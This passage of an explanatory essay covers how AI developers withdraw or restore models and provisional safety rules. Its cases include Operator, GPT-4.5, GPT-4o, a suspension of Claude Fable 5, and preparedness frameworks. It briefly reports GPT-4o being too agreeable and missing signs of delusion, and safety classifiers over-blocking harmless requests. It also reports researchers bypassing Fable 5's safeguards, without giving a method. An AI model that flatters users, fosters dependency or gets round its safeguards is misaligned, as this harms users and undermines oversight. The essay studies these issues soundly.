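The record quotes the test from the original grant so that nobody can loosen it after seeing the results. The record should also include the objection, so that a later reader understands why there is an exception for database moves and doesn't delete it.

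### Two previews that ended

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser to do tasks, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI already planned to build the agent into ChatGPT once it was confident that this was safe and usable at scale (*Introducing Operator*, 2025).

OpenAI did so on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), many of the requests people had made to Operator were better suited to the company's research tool, so the company combined the two. The Operator site would stay open for "a few more weeks", with no exact closing date.

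OpenAI learned something about its users from the preview and gave them a replacement before withdrawing the original. It also strengthened Operator's controls, although it considered the new agent riskier overall because it had more tools and more users. The announcement gives no figures on Operator's mistakes, so it is not a full record of confirmation.

OpenAI took much longer to withdraw GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model. On 14 April 2025 it told developers that it would remove the preview version from its API, the interface through which their programs use its models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum (2025) gives the shutdown date as 14 July and the recommended replacement as GPT-4.1. Techzine reported that OpenAI was removing the preview because GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and because OpenAI wanted to prioritize future models.

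One developer on the forum did not accept GPT-4.1 as a replacement, having found it better than the older GPT-4o but far behind GPT-4.5. Developers had three months' notice, but with less than a month left, VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* described anguish and confusion among them.

People who used GPT-4.5 through another company's product could get less warning. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025), dated 20 June, announced that its coding assistant would drop the model on 7 July, 17 days later.

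Meanwhile, ChatGPT's paying subscribers kept the preview. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, brought it back for Pro users only, and retired it in June 2026 after 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives the retirement date as 27 June, while *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* gives 26 June. The preview therefore ended almost a year later for one group of users than for another, so anyone recording its end needs a date for each.

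### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing older models from ChatGPT as each account received the new one. These included GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the company gave no notice period.

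Users protested at once. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, admitted that not keeping the model available for a while "was a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). Turley had not expected people to be so attached to the model.

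Researchers disagree about what people had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users depended on the model for their work, while others had formed a bond with it and grieved its loss. It also found that taking away users' choice helped turn complaints into protests about fairness and autonomy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. This doesn't account for everyone who complained. Willison quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and found that GPT-5's differences got in the way.

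Attachment also makes popularity a poor reason to keep a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman's promise mentioned only usage. Heavy use would have been a reason to keep the model if convenience were the only issue, but it also exposed more people to those failures.

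The restored access was provisional, with no end date, and lasted six months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that users had needed time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth, but that newer models now let them adjust the tone and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

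This was a proper decision, with a reason, evidence and a staged withdrawal, though 15 days barely counts as "plenty of notice". The 0.1% figure also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. With 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

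Sometimes a developer has to withdraw a model without giving users notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using that model and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

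The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*; Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

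The return came with a changed safeguard, evidence about it and a known drawback, since the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. But Anthropic is the main source for the evidence and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its account also doesn't give the government's own reasons for lifting the controls.

### What made withdrawal easy or hard

| What ended | Notice | What users could turn to | Did it come back? |
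|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in the API, July 2025 | 3 months | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Operator's site, summer 2025 | "A few more weeks" | ChatGPT agent | No |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Yes, within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days, longer for some business uses | Newer models with adjustable tone | No |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days | GPT-5.5 | No |
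| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Other Claude models | Yes, after 19 days |

The two removals of GPT-4o are the most useful comparison because the model and the company were the same. By the second removal, OpenAI had given some notice, improved the replacement and let most users switch at their own pace. All three things had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

How long a change has been in use also affects how hard it is to withdraw. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed it four days later because it made the model too agreeable. In June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini within a week, after automated monitoring detected more content flags. In both cases people could go back to a version they already knew. A maker that watches a change closely in its first days can undo it before anyone has built on it.

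Operator was easier to close than GPT-4o because OpenAI had said from the start what it planned to do with Operator and had kept the preview small. GPT-4o users had no reason to expect that their default model might be removed on the day its successor arrived.

### Steps for a withdrawal

1. **Measure who depends on it.** The owner should count the people who could use the arrangement, the people who do, and the work that would stop without it. A small share can include a hospital or a person in distress.
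2. **Test the replacement on users' real tasks.** The heaviest users should try it before the announcement, because a better average score won't help someone whose particular task gets worse.
3. **Give notice that people can use.** The period should be long enough for the slowest important group to move, and should include companies that have to warn customers of their own. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that OpenAI gave about 30 days' notice before closing its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026, and that users had to export their own bookmarks and history.
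4. **Reduce access in stages.** The owner can first stop new sign-ups, then remove the option from the default menu, then switch it off for an hour on a weekday. The short outage reveals forgotten dependencies while someone is there to restore service.
5. **Let people report harm from the removal.** One named team should receive the reports and have the power to help a single customer without reopening access for everyone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* directs unresolved problems with data access to its support staff. For a chatbot that people confide in, the team also needs a plan for users in distress.
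6. **Limit reversals.** The notice should state which harms would justify a delay. Any return should cover only existing users and have its own end date, perhaps 60 days later, and a second return should need a different approver.

The last step matters because people won't move if they expect the maker to give in. Suppose moving costs a customer $3,000 now, or $5,000 in a rush after the shutdown. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the maker will give in, the expected cost of waiting is $2,500, which is less than the cost of moving now. If the customer thinks the chance is only 10%, the expected cost of waiting rises to $4,500 and the customer moves.

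If the arrangement is dangerous, the order changes. The owner stops it first and helps people afterwards.

### OpenAI's "Beta" safety framework

Safety rules can be provisional as well. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, labelling it "Beta" and calling it a "living document". This implied that the framework would change, but the label came with no date for that. OpenAI also described its own risk thresholds as speculative. The rules still applied. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if its risk was "high" or lower.

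OpenAI revised the framework almost 16 months later, on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. It also replaced the "medium" limit on deployment with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgement. OpenAI replaced the old rules deliberately, but the announcement doesn't explain how they had worked in particular releases.

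The revision also allowed a new kind of exemption. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

One argument for this is that if anyone can already get a dangerous ability elsewhere, withholding it may prevent little harm while greatly burdening legitimate users. The conditions are also stricter than those of many exemptions, because they require evidence and a public statement. But the announcement includes no date or event that would restore the original requirement.

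Repeated adjustments could also gradually lower the standard. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. If the next rival blocks 70%, OpenAI could drop to 75%. Each step might look minor if the company measured the added risk from the previous step, as NASA's engineers did with damaged seals. To prevent this, OpenAI should compare every adjustment with the original requirement and let each one expire.

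In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were by then approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI denied that its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. A review date, or a rule requiring a review when a model comes within one level of the highest threshold, would have made the timing depend less on events.

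### Precautions that stay without a review

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. Level 3 adds stronger security and more protection against misuse, particularly for biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model was capable enough to need Level 3, but it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the decision as a "precautionary, provisional action".

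The record is better than most. It names the people who decided, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive. They had a report from the team that tested the model, a critique from a second internal team and the views of outside experts. The card also reports that the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer in an early rerun of Anthropic's biology prompts. But its account of the release decision sets no date for settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

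OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Both companies were right not to wait for proof, because it might have come from an actual attack.

A precaution of this kind can outlast its reason as easily as an exemption can. People may be blamed if something goes wrong after they lift it, but they rarely have to answer for the harmless requests it blocks if they leave it in place. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless requests, and the model receives ten million harmless requests a day. The classifier then blocks 10,000 of them a day, some from students or doctors. That may be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but a review might find a narrower classifier that stops the same attacks while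 blocking half as many harmless requests.

An exemption should lapse if nobody acts, but a precautionary safeguard should stay on, because a missed meeting is no reason to remove it. The reviewers should instead have a deadline for deciding whether to keep the safeguard, and a senior manager outside the team should be told if they miss it.

By that date, a named person should record one of three findings: the model needs the safeguard, it doesn't, or the evidence still can't settle the question. Anyone who records the third finding should also name the test that would settle it, the person who will run it and the date of the next decision. If the third finding is recorded twice with no new test, the company is no longer investigating the uncertainty. It should then either pay for the test or make the safeguard permanent and record its reasons.
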